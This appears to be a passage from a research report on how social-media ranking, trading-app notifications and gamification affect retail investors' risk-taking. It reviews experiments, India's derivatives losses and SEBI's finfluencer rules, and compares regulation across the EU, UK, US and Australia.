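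The broker did not choose recipients at random, so it might have picked people who were about to take more risk anyway, for instance because they had just been reading about the share. Arnold and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They allowed for changes in the recipients' trades in other shares, and they excluded people who had looked up the share on the broker's website in the previous week. They also compared recipients' trades with their own earlier trades in the same share, made after similar price moves but before the broker sent any messages. The effect remained each time. It disappeared when they pretended that the messages had gone out one, two or three days earlier, as it should if the messages were the cause.

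These checks make a causal effect likely, though choosing recipients at random would have been more convincing. Leverage rose by about 0.20 for men and 0.07 for women, but the rise for women was too small to distinguish from zero. It rose by 0.21 for people under 35 and 0.14 for people aged 55 and over.

Notifications differ from rankings, but both let a company choose which investment comes to someone's attention and when. The broker's customers were already trading leveraged products, so the results show how a prompt affects people who already take high risks, but not whether it would lead a saver to take them.

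### Experiments on trading apps

Regulators have tested design features by randomly assigning people to them. In *Digital engagement practices* (2024), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues ran an online experiment with 9,140 people for the FCA, the UK regulator. Each participant had five minutes to trade six invented shares and three invented funds, split equally among low, medium and high risk. They started with 50p of real money and kept any gains.

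Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and every trade after the initial choice cost 2% of its value. The best plan was therefore to pick investments at the start and leave them alone. Participants could spend the rest of the time earning a penny for each short code they copied out.

A control group used a plain app, and four other groups each used the same app with one feature added. The table shows Gathergood and colleagues' statistically significant results.

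| Feature | Number of trades | Share of trades in the riskiest investments | Share of final portfolio in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain app | 13.6 | 36% | 30% |
| Pop-up notifications about price moves | +11% | +3.5 points | No clear change |
| Points that improved the odds in a £10 prize draw | +12% | +2 points | No clear change |
| Prices that flashed red and green | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
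| Leaderboard of top traders | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Trades can become riskier while final portfolios stay the same. Someone who buys and sells the same volatile share five times has made ten risky trades and ends up holding none of it. That person pays ten fees and takes risk while holding the share, but their final portfolio would show neither. A study of feeds that counted only trades could therefore report a rise in risk where a study of final holdings reported none.

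The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk shares, never the low-risk funds, so part of the shift towards risky trades may come from what the messages were about. If the app had sent a message every 15 seconds about a diversified fund, it might have shifted trades towards lower risk.

Participants aged 18 to 34 ended up with riskier portfolios than older ones when they had notifications, points or the leaderboard. This result is less certain than the main ones because it is one of several subgroup comparisons. Trading with 50p for five minutes is also very different from trading with $5,000 for a month, although it is telling that people paid to trade when they had no reason to.

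The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC, 2022) had earlier tested points and a list of the most-traded shares in an experiment that gave 2,430 people $10,000 each in play money. OSC reported that people who received points for trading made 39% more trades, even though the points were worth at most 8 cents. People who saw the list were 14% more likely to trade the listed shares, but they did not trade more often overall. In OSC's later trial, promotional posts also changed what people bought but not how much they traded.

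The rewards and reminders in these experiments mainly increased activity, while the list redirected it. A social feed is more like the list because it also ranks items. If it works the same way, its effect on risk will depend on what it ranks highest and what people would have bought otherwise.

### Who chooses the more exciting app

Part of the apparent effect of a platform's design comes from the people it attracts. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican tested game-like features such as confetti and achievement badges in a randomised online experiment (*Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*) and found that they raised trading volume by an average of 5.17%. But people who preferred the game-like platform already differed from the others. This self-selection explained 70% of the gap in trading between the two kinds of platform, and the features themselves explained the other 30%.

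Suppose users of an app with confetti make 30 trades a month and users of a plain app make 20. If the same split applied, 7 of the 10 extra trades would be due to the kind of person who picks the confetti app, and 3 to the confetti itself. A regulator that banned confetti would then expect the app's users to make about 27 trades a month, not 20.

The same experiment included notifications about price trends. These helped people learn if their beliefs about prices were accurate, but reinforced their mistakes if their beliefs were wrong. An average across both groups could hide these opposite effects.

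It is less clear whether the game-like features increased risk. Investment Executive's *Study finds 'gamified' apps push DIY traders to make riskier investments* described an earlier version of the research, in which users of the game-like app took more risk, especially with volatile assets. The abstract of the published version reports the rise in trading volume but no rise in risk.

Self-selection may also explain much of what researchers see in real accounts. *Playing the market*, by Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, linked trading records from several UK apps to users' credit files. After allowing for demographics, large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on apps with many attention-grabbing features than on apps with few. The researchers warn against treating this gap as an effect of the apps. If self-selection accounted for 70% of this gap too, the features would be responsible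 for about 1.4 points. But the 70% refers to trading volume in an experiment, and the share could be quite different for losses on real apps.

Comparing people with themselves removes some of this problem. In *Smartphone Investing*, Kalda, Loos and colleagues used records from two German banks to compare trades the same investor made in the same month on a smartphone and by other means. On their phones, people bought more risky assets, more assets with a small chance of a very large gain, and more assets that had recently done well, and the effect was not temporary.

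After these investors started using smartphones, they bought riskier assets on other platforms too. If they had just kept their riskier trades for their phones, their other trades should have become safer. They may still have started trading by phone because they were becoming more interested in speculation, and a comparison within one month only partly addresses that possibility.

Kalda and colleagues found that neither digital nudges nor screen size mechanically drove the result. The assets people traded and the hours when they traded explained part of it. This complicates premise 5, because it suggests that easy access can raise risk-taking whatever the ranking. A saver who can buy a token in bed at midnight may do so more often than one who has to sit down at a computer, even if both see the same posts, and changing the ranking would not remove that difference.

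### How an algorithm's goal sets the direction

A ranking can influence what people choose without leading them to take more risk. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) demonstrated this in an experiment with 284 people in the US, using lotteries that paid $10, $5 or nothing, with different chances. Schleef first measured how much each person liked risk by asking for the smallest guaranteed amount they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. A cautious person might accept $3, while someone who enjoys risk might want $7.

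In each round, an algorithm picked ten lotteries out of 20 and put them in order. One algorithm ranked them by their estimated value to that person. The other served a platform that had to pay out the winnings. It looked for lotteries that the person would value but that would cost the platform little:

platform score = value to the user − average payout

Both terms run from 0 to 1, so an average payout of $5 counts as 0.5. The table shows this formula's results for three lotteries and two invented users. The cautious user values a payout of x dollars at √(x/10), and the risk-seeking user values it at (x/10)².

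| Lottery | Average payout | Value to cautious user | Platform score, cautious user | Value to risk-lover | Platform score, risk-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | $5.00 | 0.71 | **0.21** | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Even chance of $10 or $5 | $7.50 | **0.85** | 0.10 | **0.63** | −0.13 |
| Even chance of $10 or nothing | $5.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | **0.00** |

Both users would be best off with the second lottery, which never pays less than $5 and often pays more. The platform's formula instead matches each user's taste for risk, putting the certain $5 first for the cautious user and the all-or-nothing bet first for the risk-lover.

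People in the experiment did worse with the platform's algorithm, choosing lotteries with an average payout about $0.70 lower in each round. For someone neutral about risk, that meant a fall from about $6.00 to $5.30. People picked the top-ranked lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the algorithm that served their interests, so they did not follow the ranking blindly. But they could choose only from the ten lotteries that the algorithm had selected.

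Participants were also poor at judging which algorithm to use. Schleef gave each person $1 to keep or spend on better odds of getting their preferred algorithm for the last ten rounds. On average, they spent a net $0.14 in favour of the algorithm that served their interests, but the amounts had little relation to how much they stood to gain from it.

The platform in this experiment had no incentive to promote risk. Brokers that earn a fee on every trade have a different goal, as do platforms that rank posts by predicted engagement. Whether ranking by engagement moves users toward riskier content depends on premise 2, that risky content draws more response than mild content.

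Other experiments also suggest that the goal matters. Gathergood and colleagues describe a laboratory study for the French financial regulator in which people divided money between a safe and a risky asset. Awarding badges for safe or risky portfolios could raise the amount people put in the corresponding asset. A button that copied the most successful participant of the previous four periods increased risk-taking. Over so few periods, the most successful participant is likely to be someone who took a big risk and was lucky.

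Game-like features can also encourage caution. Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* reports that they modestly increased diversification in a newer experiment, in which more than 4,000 Canadians each built a hypothetical $10,000 portfolio. The same features that lead people to trade too much can therefore lead them to diversify, if the designer rewards it.

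### What experiments on social feeds can add

In the nearest equivalent for a social feed, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. The experiment measured political outcomes, so it provides no direct evidence about trading, but it does test how changing only the feed's design affects real users.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views about policy and current events. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other side did not change detectably. Opinions about the news may be easier to shift than a settled identity. If the same is true of financial views, a feed might change a saver's current opinion of bitcoin well before it changes whether they see themselves as an investor.

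The feed also changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These figures come from 556 people who shared their account names. Among people who started on the algorithm, the share was about 10% whether or not they switched it off.

This asymmetry matters for premise 5, which claims both that the ranking is a cause and that another ranking would reduce the harm. The first claim can be true without the second, because people may keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. A test that only switched the algorithm off might therefore show no effect even if the algorithm had caused the harm. Gauthier and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which switching users to a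 chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Even if the researchers had collected trading records, their experiment would have been too small to detect most plausible effects. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, with roughly 600 assigned to stay on it and 600 to switch. If 4% of those assigned to stay took up speculative trading during the study, about 8% of those assigned to switch would have to do so for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. About 15% of all participants also said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which would make any effect look smaller.

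Switching a whole algorithm on or off also changes many things at once, including how much people use the platform and how many posts they see from strangers. Gauthier and colleagues mention another study on X that used a more precise method. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the algorithmic feed, and this changed how users felt about the other party. A financial version could move only speculative posts, which would come much closer to testing whether ranking affects how much risk people take.

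Researchers can also match trading records with social media activity, although this doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. In the draft paper *To the Moon or Bust*, Eliner and Kobilov (2023) combined trades on a global platform with comments on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about speculative trading. When people opened a position in a share on a day of unusually heavy discussion about it, they earned 1.6–2.8% less than on other positions opened the same day. However, a jump in the share's price may have prompted both the discussion and the trading. The comparison is also based on how much people discussed a share, not on which comments Reddit placed at the top.

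### How far the trading-app results carry over

Users of a trading app can buy in one or two taps, while a saver who watches a clip on a social feed may not have a trading account. The same nudge could therefore affect the saver much less.

But a social feed acts before people open a trading app, so it can reach many more of them. Suppose 10,000 savers see a clip that promotes a token. One in a hundred opens a trading app, and a fifth of those buy, so there are 20 buyers. If the app then features the token on a list that raises purchases by 5.6%, there will be about 21. If the feed instead shows the clip to 15,000 people, there will be 30, as long as the extra viewers are as interested as the first 10,000. They may well be less interested, because a feed first shows a clip to the people who seem most likely to respond. Some of the extra buyers might also have found the token without the feed.

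The lists on trading apps are also less personal than a social feed. Zhu and colleagues note that rules in China and the US largely prevent investment platforms from recommending specific funds or shares to individuals without a registered adviser, so many of these platforms show everyone the same top performers. A social feed can detect that one saver lingers on stories about quick riches and another on stories about paying off a mortgage. Results from a shared list may therefore understate a feed's effect on the first saver and overstate its effect on the second.

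Findings about notifications may apply to video platforms more easily than findings about lists, because notifications reach people who were not thinking about investing. But the financial results come from messages about a named share, sent to people who could trade it immediately. A notification that a favourite creator has posted a new video is a much weaker prompt to buy anything.

These differences would shrink if a social platform let people buy a token or share from the post they were watching. One company would control the ranking of posts, the notifications and the buy button. It would earn money from attention and perhaps from trades, which would give it a more direct reason to favour posts that lead to frequent trading. The extra steps that now give a saver time to reconsider would mostly disappear. Users of the Nordic social trading platform did not copy purchases of leveraged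 products, but this offers limited reassurance because they saw no videos designed to persuade them.

Such a company would also have the missing data on both the posts it displayed and the purchases that followed, so it could test changes to its ranking on a random share of its users. OSC's *Gamification Revisited* encourages firms that run trading platforms to run such experiments on their own features, and to look for good effects, such as better diversification, as well as bad ones.

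## User controls, warnings and rules that could interrupt escalation

Controls, warnings and rules could interrupt a saver's path from budgeting clips to a losing trade at several points. The saver can tell the platform to stop showing a subject, a trading app can display a warning, and regulators can restrict what creators post, what brokers sell or how platforms rank posts. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, mostly on subjects other than investing.

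### Telling TikTok to stop

Kaplan and colleagues tested how well TikTok users can clear their feeds of a subject they have been watching, using cooking, fitness and sports betting. Betting is the closest of these to speculative trading, and the researchers note that betting videos may encourage risky financial decisions.

A fair test needs several accounts with the same history, so the researchers built one account and copied its history to new ones. They used the original account to search for a subject and watch 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in its For You feed, watching those on the subject in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. They recorded the messages the app sent TikTok about this viewing and sent matching messages from the new accounts. TikTok then treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos. In a check, TikTok showed an original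 account and its four copies statistically indistinguishable shares of cooking videos, well above the shares it showed three accounts with no history.

The original accounts' feeds adapted quickly. Betting made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. Cooking also reached 44.5%, against a baseline of 8.5%, and fitness reached 38%, against 1.5%.

In a first test, on cooking, pairs of copied accounts behaved in three different ways for another 200 videos each.

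| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The button worked even though these accounts had watched each cooking video before pressing it, and watching is normally a sign of interest.

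Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. They found no clear difference in the other runs.

After these 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the subject for another 200, while matching accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the subject than those that kept rejecting it.

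| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The low numbers for betting may understate relapse, because the researchers used a strict test, at the 99% confidence level. If an account that kept rejecting betting saw 4 betting videos in 200, the account compared with it would have had to see about 15 to count as a relapse. Even 12, three times as many, would not have counted. Betting videos are also rarer than cooking videos, so an account that had cleared them from its feed would have had fewer chances to show renewed interest.

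One would also expect a relapse from a system that responds to behaviour, since these accounts had started watching again. That is useful for someone who has changed their mind, but if someone is trying to give up betting or day trading, a few evenings of watching again could undo the effect of pressing the button.

The test accounts rejected every video on the subject. Real users may tire of doing that and get worse results. They may also get better results, because someone who drops a subject usually watches something else, which gives TikTok another interest to serve. The test accounts had no replacement interest. Kaplan and colleagues say their results do not contradict users who complain that the button fails, since a statistically clear fall can still leave more videos on a subject than the user wants.

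### Why rejecting a subject may not lower the risk

Most savers worried about escalation want to see fewer options clips but just as many budgeting clips. The tests on the three subjects don't show whether "Not Interested" can do this, because the accounts rejected a whole subject each time. If TikTok treats "Not Interested" on an options clip as a rejection of finance, the budgeting clips may disappear too, and the speculative share of the remaining finance clips could stay the same.

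TikTok also lets users block keywords and refresh their feeds, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test either control. A saver could block "memecoin" and "leverage", but blocking "leverage" would also hide a regulator's warning about it, and creators can avoid a blocked word by inventing another.

Even a control that worked perfectly on speculative videos would need repeated use if the saver's habits stayed the same. In the earlier drift example, each round multiplied the odds of a speculative video by 1.2. Suppose speculative videos make up half of the financial videos, and pressing the button cuts their share to 8%. If the saver then watches as before, the share will return to about half after 13 more rounds.

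Users could instead choose a different ranking algorithm, but people in Schleef's lottery experiment were poor at judging which algorithm served them best. Controls also help only users who notice a problem, and someone enjoying a series of crypto clips in a rising market has no reason to use them.

### Warnings before a trade

A warning can reach people who have not noticed a problem. In the Ontario trading game, general warnings shown before a promotion worked, but a risk message that players had to click through before buying did not.

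India uses a warning of the second kind on real traders. According to CFA Institute's *India's Derivatives Market and Retail Investors* (2025), the Securities and Exchange Board of India requires trading apps to show a risk message that users must click before they can trade. Millions of people clicked and traded anyway. This fits the Ontario result but doesn't prove that the message is useless, because there is no comparison group of Indian traders who didn't see it.

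Platforms could put warnings in the feed, before users open a trading app. They would need to check what users see after a warning, since a Chinese platform's bedtime reminders increased late-night use.

### India's derivatives boom

India is the largest case in which a regulator has acted on both the risky product and the people who promote it online. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a SEBI study, uses client records from 15 large brokers, whose clients include about 90% of the individuals who trade futures and options on Indian shares and share indices. The table shows losses after trading costs.

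| Year to March | Individual traders | Share who lost money | Total net loss | Average net loss per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.27 million | 90.2% | ₹408 billion | ₹96,000 |
| 2023 | 5.84 million | 91.5% | ₹657 billion | ₹113,000 |
| 2024 | 8.63 million | 91.1% | ₹748 billion | ₹87,000 |
| 2025 | 9.81 million | 90.9% | ₹1,118 billion | ₹114,000 |
| 2026 | 7.86 million | 87.7% | ₹917 billion | ₹117,000 |

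The average loss in the latest year was roughly $1,300. About three-quarters of the traders whose income SEBI knew declared less than ₹500,000 a year, so that loss would be several months' pay for many of them. People under 30 made up 43% of traders, up from 31% four years earlier. In the latest year, 89% of these younger traders lost money, compared with 81% of traders over 60.

Most of these traders bought or sold options, often within hours of expiry. In the year to March 2026, 59% of index options trading took place on the day the contract expired. Index options accounted for 78% of individuals' net losses.

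In the same figures, 35% of people who had traded derivatives in the last two years held no shares or share funds in March 2026. Some may have sold their holdings to pay for losses, but others may have started with options instead of moving from funds to shares to options, as escalation is usually described.

From November 2024, SEBI made the products harder to trade. It let each exchange offer weekly contracts on only one index, raised the minimum contract size and made option buyers pay the full premium upfront. The government had raised the tax on these trades the month before. In the following financial year, the number of traders in the broker sample fell by 20%, its first fall in the series. It fell by 37% among the smallest traders, those with less than ₹10,000 of annual turnover, and rose by 3% among those with more than ₹100 million.

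Trading did not become safer for the people who stayed. The average loss rose slightly, and by the second half of the year daily trading in index options, measured by premiums paid, exceeded its level before the new rules. The lower share of losers may only mean that many unsuccessful traders had left. Patankar and Rath call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that the rules caused the fall. But the timing and pattern are consistent with that explanation, since a larger minimum contract would mainly deter people with little money.

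### India's rules on finfluencers

Under the rules of SEBI, India's securities regulator, anyone may explain how a mutual fund works, but a creator who recommends a security or makes claims about returns must register as an adviser or analyst. In *India's Regulator Deletes 120,000 Social Media Posts from Unregulated Finfluencers*, Adoni (2026) reports that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, described this as the line between free expression and misleading investors.

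SEBI has also tried to cut off the money and materials that unregistered creators rely on. *Clicks and Credibility 2.0*, a report for CFA Institute (Kapur, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), lists several measures. Registered firms may not work with unregistered creators who give advice or make performance claims. People who call themselves educators face limits on using live market prices, because a lesson that uses this morning's share price can work as a tip. Registered firms must show their registration details on their social media profiles and posts. In early 2025, SEBI barred an influencer and five others from the market and impounded more than ₹530 million of alleged gains.

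By the end of February 2026, SEBI had flagged 133,000 misleading posts to platforms. According to Adoni, Pandey put the number of posts removed at more than 120,000, which suggests platforms usually comply. SEBI uses its own AI tool to search for such posts. In October 2026, it was still having thousands taken down every month, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran.

Removal usually comes after a post has spread. If a clip gets 80% of its views in two days and comes down after a week, removal prevents at most a fifth of the views. The number of removals also measures SEBI's effort rather than whether viewers now see fewer such posts.

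CFA Institute's two studies give some idea of how creators responded. The first examined 51 prominent Indian finfluencers in 2024. The second, from January to October 2025, followed the 48 who were still active.

| | 2024 (51 creators) | 2025 (48 creators) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered with SEBI | 2% | 6% |
| Told viewers to buy, sell or hold a particular share | 33% | 33% |
| Did not adequately disclose sponsorships or other interests | 63% | 37% |

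The number of registered creators rose from one to three. Of the 16 who gave explicit recommendations in 2025, 14 were unregistered. So the behaviour SEBI most wanted to stop was as common as before, even in a group of mostly famous creators whom a regulator could easily find.

The fall in poor disclosure would be the biggest improvement, yet Kapur and colleagues do not mention it in their summary of the changes. The two studies may have counted differently. The 2025 figure includes creators who may have had no sponsors to disclose.

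The count of recommendations also misses much of the risk. It includes only calls to trade a named company's shares, so it would leave out a video urging viewers to buy index options, which caused most of the losses.

Some of the activity has moved outside recommendation feeds. Kapur and colleagues describe creators who give advice in seminars and private groups. In October 2026 SEBI warned about invitation-only WhatsApp groups that lure people with invented stories of profit, according to Business Standard's *Sebi warns investors against fraudulent WhatsApp stock tip groups* (2026). People may still first hear of such a group through a public post, but a change in ranking cannot affect what happens inside the group.

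### Whether feeds caused the Indian losses

In India, millions of young people watch finfluencers, and nine in ten traders lose money. SEBI's trading records do not include what anyone watched, so they cannot show whether the two are linked.

The high share of traders who lose money is mostly a result of the product. Before costs, one derivatives trader's gain is another's loss, and individuals in India trade against professional firms with much faster systems. In the latest year, costs raised the share who lost from 82.1% to 87.7%. Loss rates are similar in other countries and periods. France's regulator found in 2014 that 89% of individuals who traded contracts for difference and currencies had lost money over four years, before TikTok existed. SEBI has also accused Jane Street, a New York trading firm, of manipulating an index of bank shares at the expense of small traders. The firm disputes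 this, and the tribunal had not ruled when CFA Institute described the case in 2025.

If feeds contributed to the rise in total losses, they probably did so by bringing in more traders. The number of traders more than doubled between the year ending March 2022 and the year ending March 2025, which explains most of the rise. Patankar and Rath attribute this growth to mobile trading apps, lower costs, easier access, weekly contracts, smaller minimum trades and a long rise in share prices, but do not list social media. CFA Institute's *Clicks and Credibility* (2025) adds that people working from home had more time to trade during market hours, and describes the growing influence of finfluencers as partly a result of the same boom.

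TikTok cannot explain the boom, because India banned the app in June 2020 and the boom happened without it. Short videos on Instagram and YouTube soon replaced it, so feeds in general could still have contributed. Outlook Money's *Sebi Investor Survey 2025* reports that 56% of investors in the SEBI Investor Survey said they turned to finfluencers for guidance. But 59% relied on friends, family or colleagues, and these conversations can spread risky trading without a ranking algorithm.

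The creators in CFA Institute's sample gained followers between 2024 and 2025, but the number of derivatives traders soon began to fall. This suggests that contract sizes and taxes can outweigh any effect of the feed, though the followers may have been watching videos on other topics.

### When a recommendation counts as advice

A broker that tells a customer to buy a particular option is making a personal recommendation, which securities law regulates. In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest. In the EU, the broker has to ask about the customer's knowledge, finances and tolerance for losses, and check that the product is suitable.

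A feed that shows someone a stranger's video about an option usually has no duty to check that the option suits them. The video's creator may be giving advice, but the platform only selects the video because the viewer is likely to watch it, and makes no claim that the option suits the viewer's finances. EU rules define a personal recommendation as one presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances, and exclude recommendations issued exclusively to the public. US law has a similar gap. The Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine publications of general circulation, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exemption to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice.

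These definitions come from a time when material was either written for one client or published to everyone. A feed falls in between, because each video is public but the selection is personal. Suppose a saver with $2,000 and no experience lingers on stories about quick riches. A platform can use that fact to choose the saver's next 20 videos, although a broker who used it to pitch options would be in trouble with regulators.

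In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with customers. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have covered social platforms that were neither brokers nor advisers.

### Rules for creators and platforms in four jurisdictions

The EU, the UK, the US and Australia all put most of the legal burden on the person who makes a financial promotion.

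| | What the law asks of creators | What the law asks of platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Present investment recommendations fairly and disclose interests | Explain the ranking; the largest platforms must offer a feed not based on profiling and assess certain risks |
| UK | Get an authorised firm's approval before promoting an investment in the course of business | Reduce users' exposure to illegal content, including unlawful financial promotions |
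| US | Disclose payment for promoting a security; register if acting as an adviser | No general federal duty on how to rank financial posts |
| Australia | Hold or be covered by a licence to give financial product advice in the course of business | No general duty on how to rank financial posts; a 2025 law provides for duties against scams |

The EU has the most extensive rules on ranking. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must disclose the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design, including their recommender systems. The listed risks include harm to consumer protection, health and minors. The list doesn't name losses from speculative trading, so a regulator would have to argue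 that they fall under one of these categories.

An unprofiled feed would stop the platform from learning that a particular saver lingers on videos about options trading. The feed could still show the saver many crypto videos during a boom if it ranks videos by general popularity. The saver also has to find the setting and prefer a less personal feed. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not undo the changes in which accounts people followed.

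In the UK, it is a crime to promote an investment in the course of business without authorisation or approval. The ban has covered most cryptoassets since October 2023. Adoni reports that a London court sentenced seven influencers in February 2026 for helping to promote an unauthorised currency-trading scheme. The Online Safety Act includes unlawful financial promotion among the offences platforms must guard against. This duty does not cover a lawful video that teaches options trading, however often the feed shows it.

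In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad protection from liability for what users post, but courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over a dangerous challenge to proceed because it considered TikTok's recommendations the company's own expression. In 2025 another appeals court ruled that Section 230 did cover Facebook's algorithm. Neither case involved financial content, and a trader who sued over losses would also have to show that the feed caused them.

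In Australia, a creator can need a licence even for general advice that doesn't consider the viewer's circumstances. A statement meant to influence a decision about a financial product can be enough to require one. This rule covers more creators than one limited to personal advice, but it doesn't govern the order in which a feed shows their posts.

### Platforms' own rules on paid promotion

In some places, platforms' rules go beyond the law. In 2021 TikTok barred creators from taking payment to promote financial products, including crypto and trading platforms. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and labels those videos for viewers. Since 2021 Google has required most companies that advertise financial services in the UK to prove that the FCA has authorised them.

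Disclosure rules depend on whether someone has paid for a post, which has little to do with how risky the product is. A sponsored clip about a savings account needs a label, but a trader who praises a token they already own may not need one, because no brand has paid them. The trader still profits if viewers push up the price. A creator who sells a trading course is advertising their own business. Rules on payment could reduce creators' incentive to make speculative videos, but only if platforms can detect undeclared deals.

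Kapur and colleagues propose that platforms limit the reach and advertising income of accounts that give investment advice without registration. Their posts would rank lower but stay online for anyone who looked for them. This might not lower risk, because registration does not guarantee that advice is safe. A registered analyst can recommend options, and someone who teaches options trading without naming a product may not need to register.

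To target escalation, a platform could stop testing speculative clips on people who have only watched mild ones, or cap the share of speculative clips in a user's feed until the user asks for more. Users who searched for options trading or followed a trader would see no change. Nobody has published a trial of either rule on a live platform, and both would depend on software that can tell clips promoting options from clips warning about them.

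### The case against intervention

Restrictions on ranking are partly restrictions on speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. A US law that capped recommendations of options-trading videos would therefore almost certainly be challenged in court. The free-speech objection is weaker against a control that users can switch on themselves, and weaker still against rules on fraud.

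Critics also worry that useful posts would disappear along with the risky ones. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, the most common response to financial advice from social media was to make a budget, and Twitter seems to have led more Americans to own shares. Many people who watch financial videos could not afford an adviser. If platforms are penalised for bad financial posts but not rewarded for good ones, it is safer for them to show less of both. CFA Institute wants tighter rules, but accepts in *India's Finfluencer Challenge* (2026) that such rules should not restrict legitimate financial education.

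Limits that protect other people would also restrict users who choose to take risks. An adult who puts 1% of their savings into memecoins for fun, knowing they will probably lose it, has not obviously made a mistake.

Deciding which traders to protect can be difficult. In February 2026 the head of India's National Stock Exchange called for minimum qualifying criteria for derivatives traders, to keep people from the "lower strata" from wasting their capital on speculation, Adoni reports. In the year to March 2026, 88% of traders with declared incomes below ₹500,000 lost money, compared with 81% of those with incomes above ₹10 million. An income test would bar the people who can least afford to lose, but it would not protect richer traders, most of whom also lose money.

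If a saver has only watched budgeting videos and never asked for speculative content, the platform, not the saver, decides whether a clip about options trading appears in the feed. Respect for users' choices therefore doesn't settle whether to show it. That principle is a much stronger reason to show such clips once the saver has searched for options, followed a trader or asked to see more.
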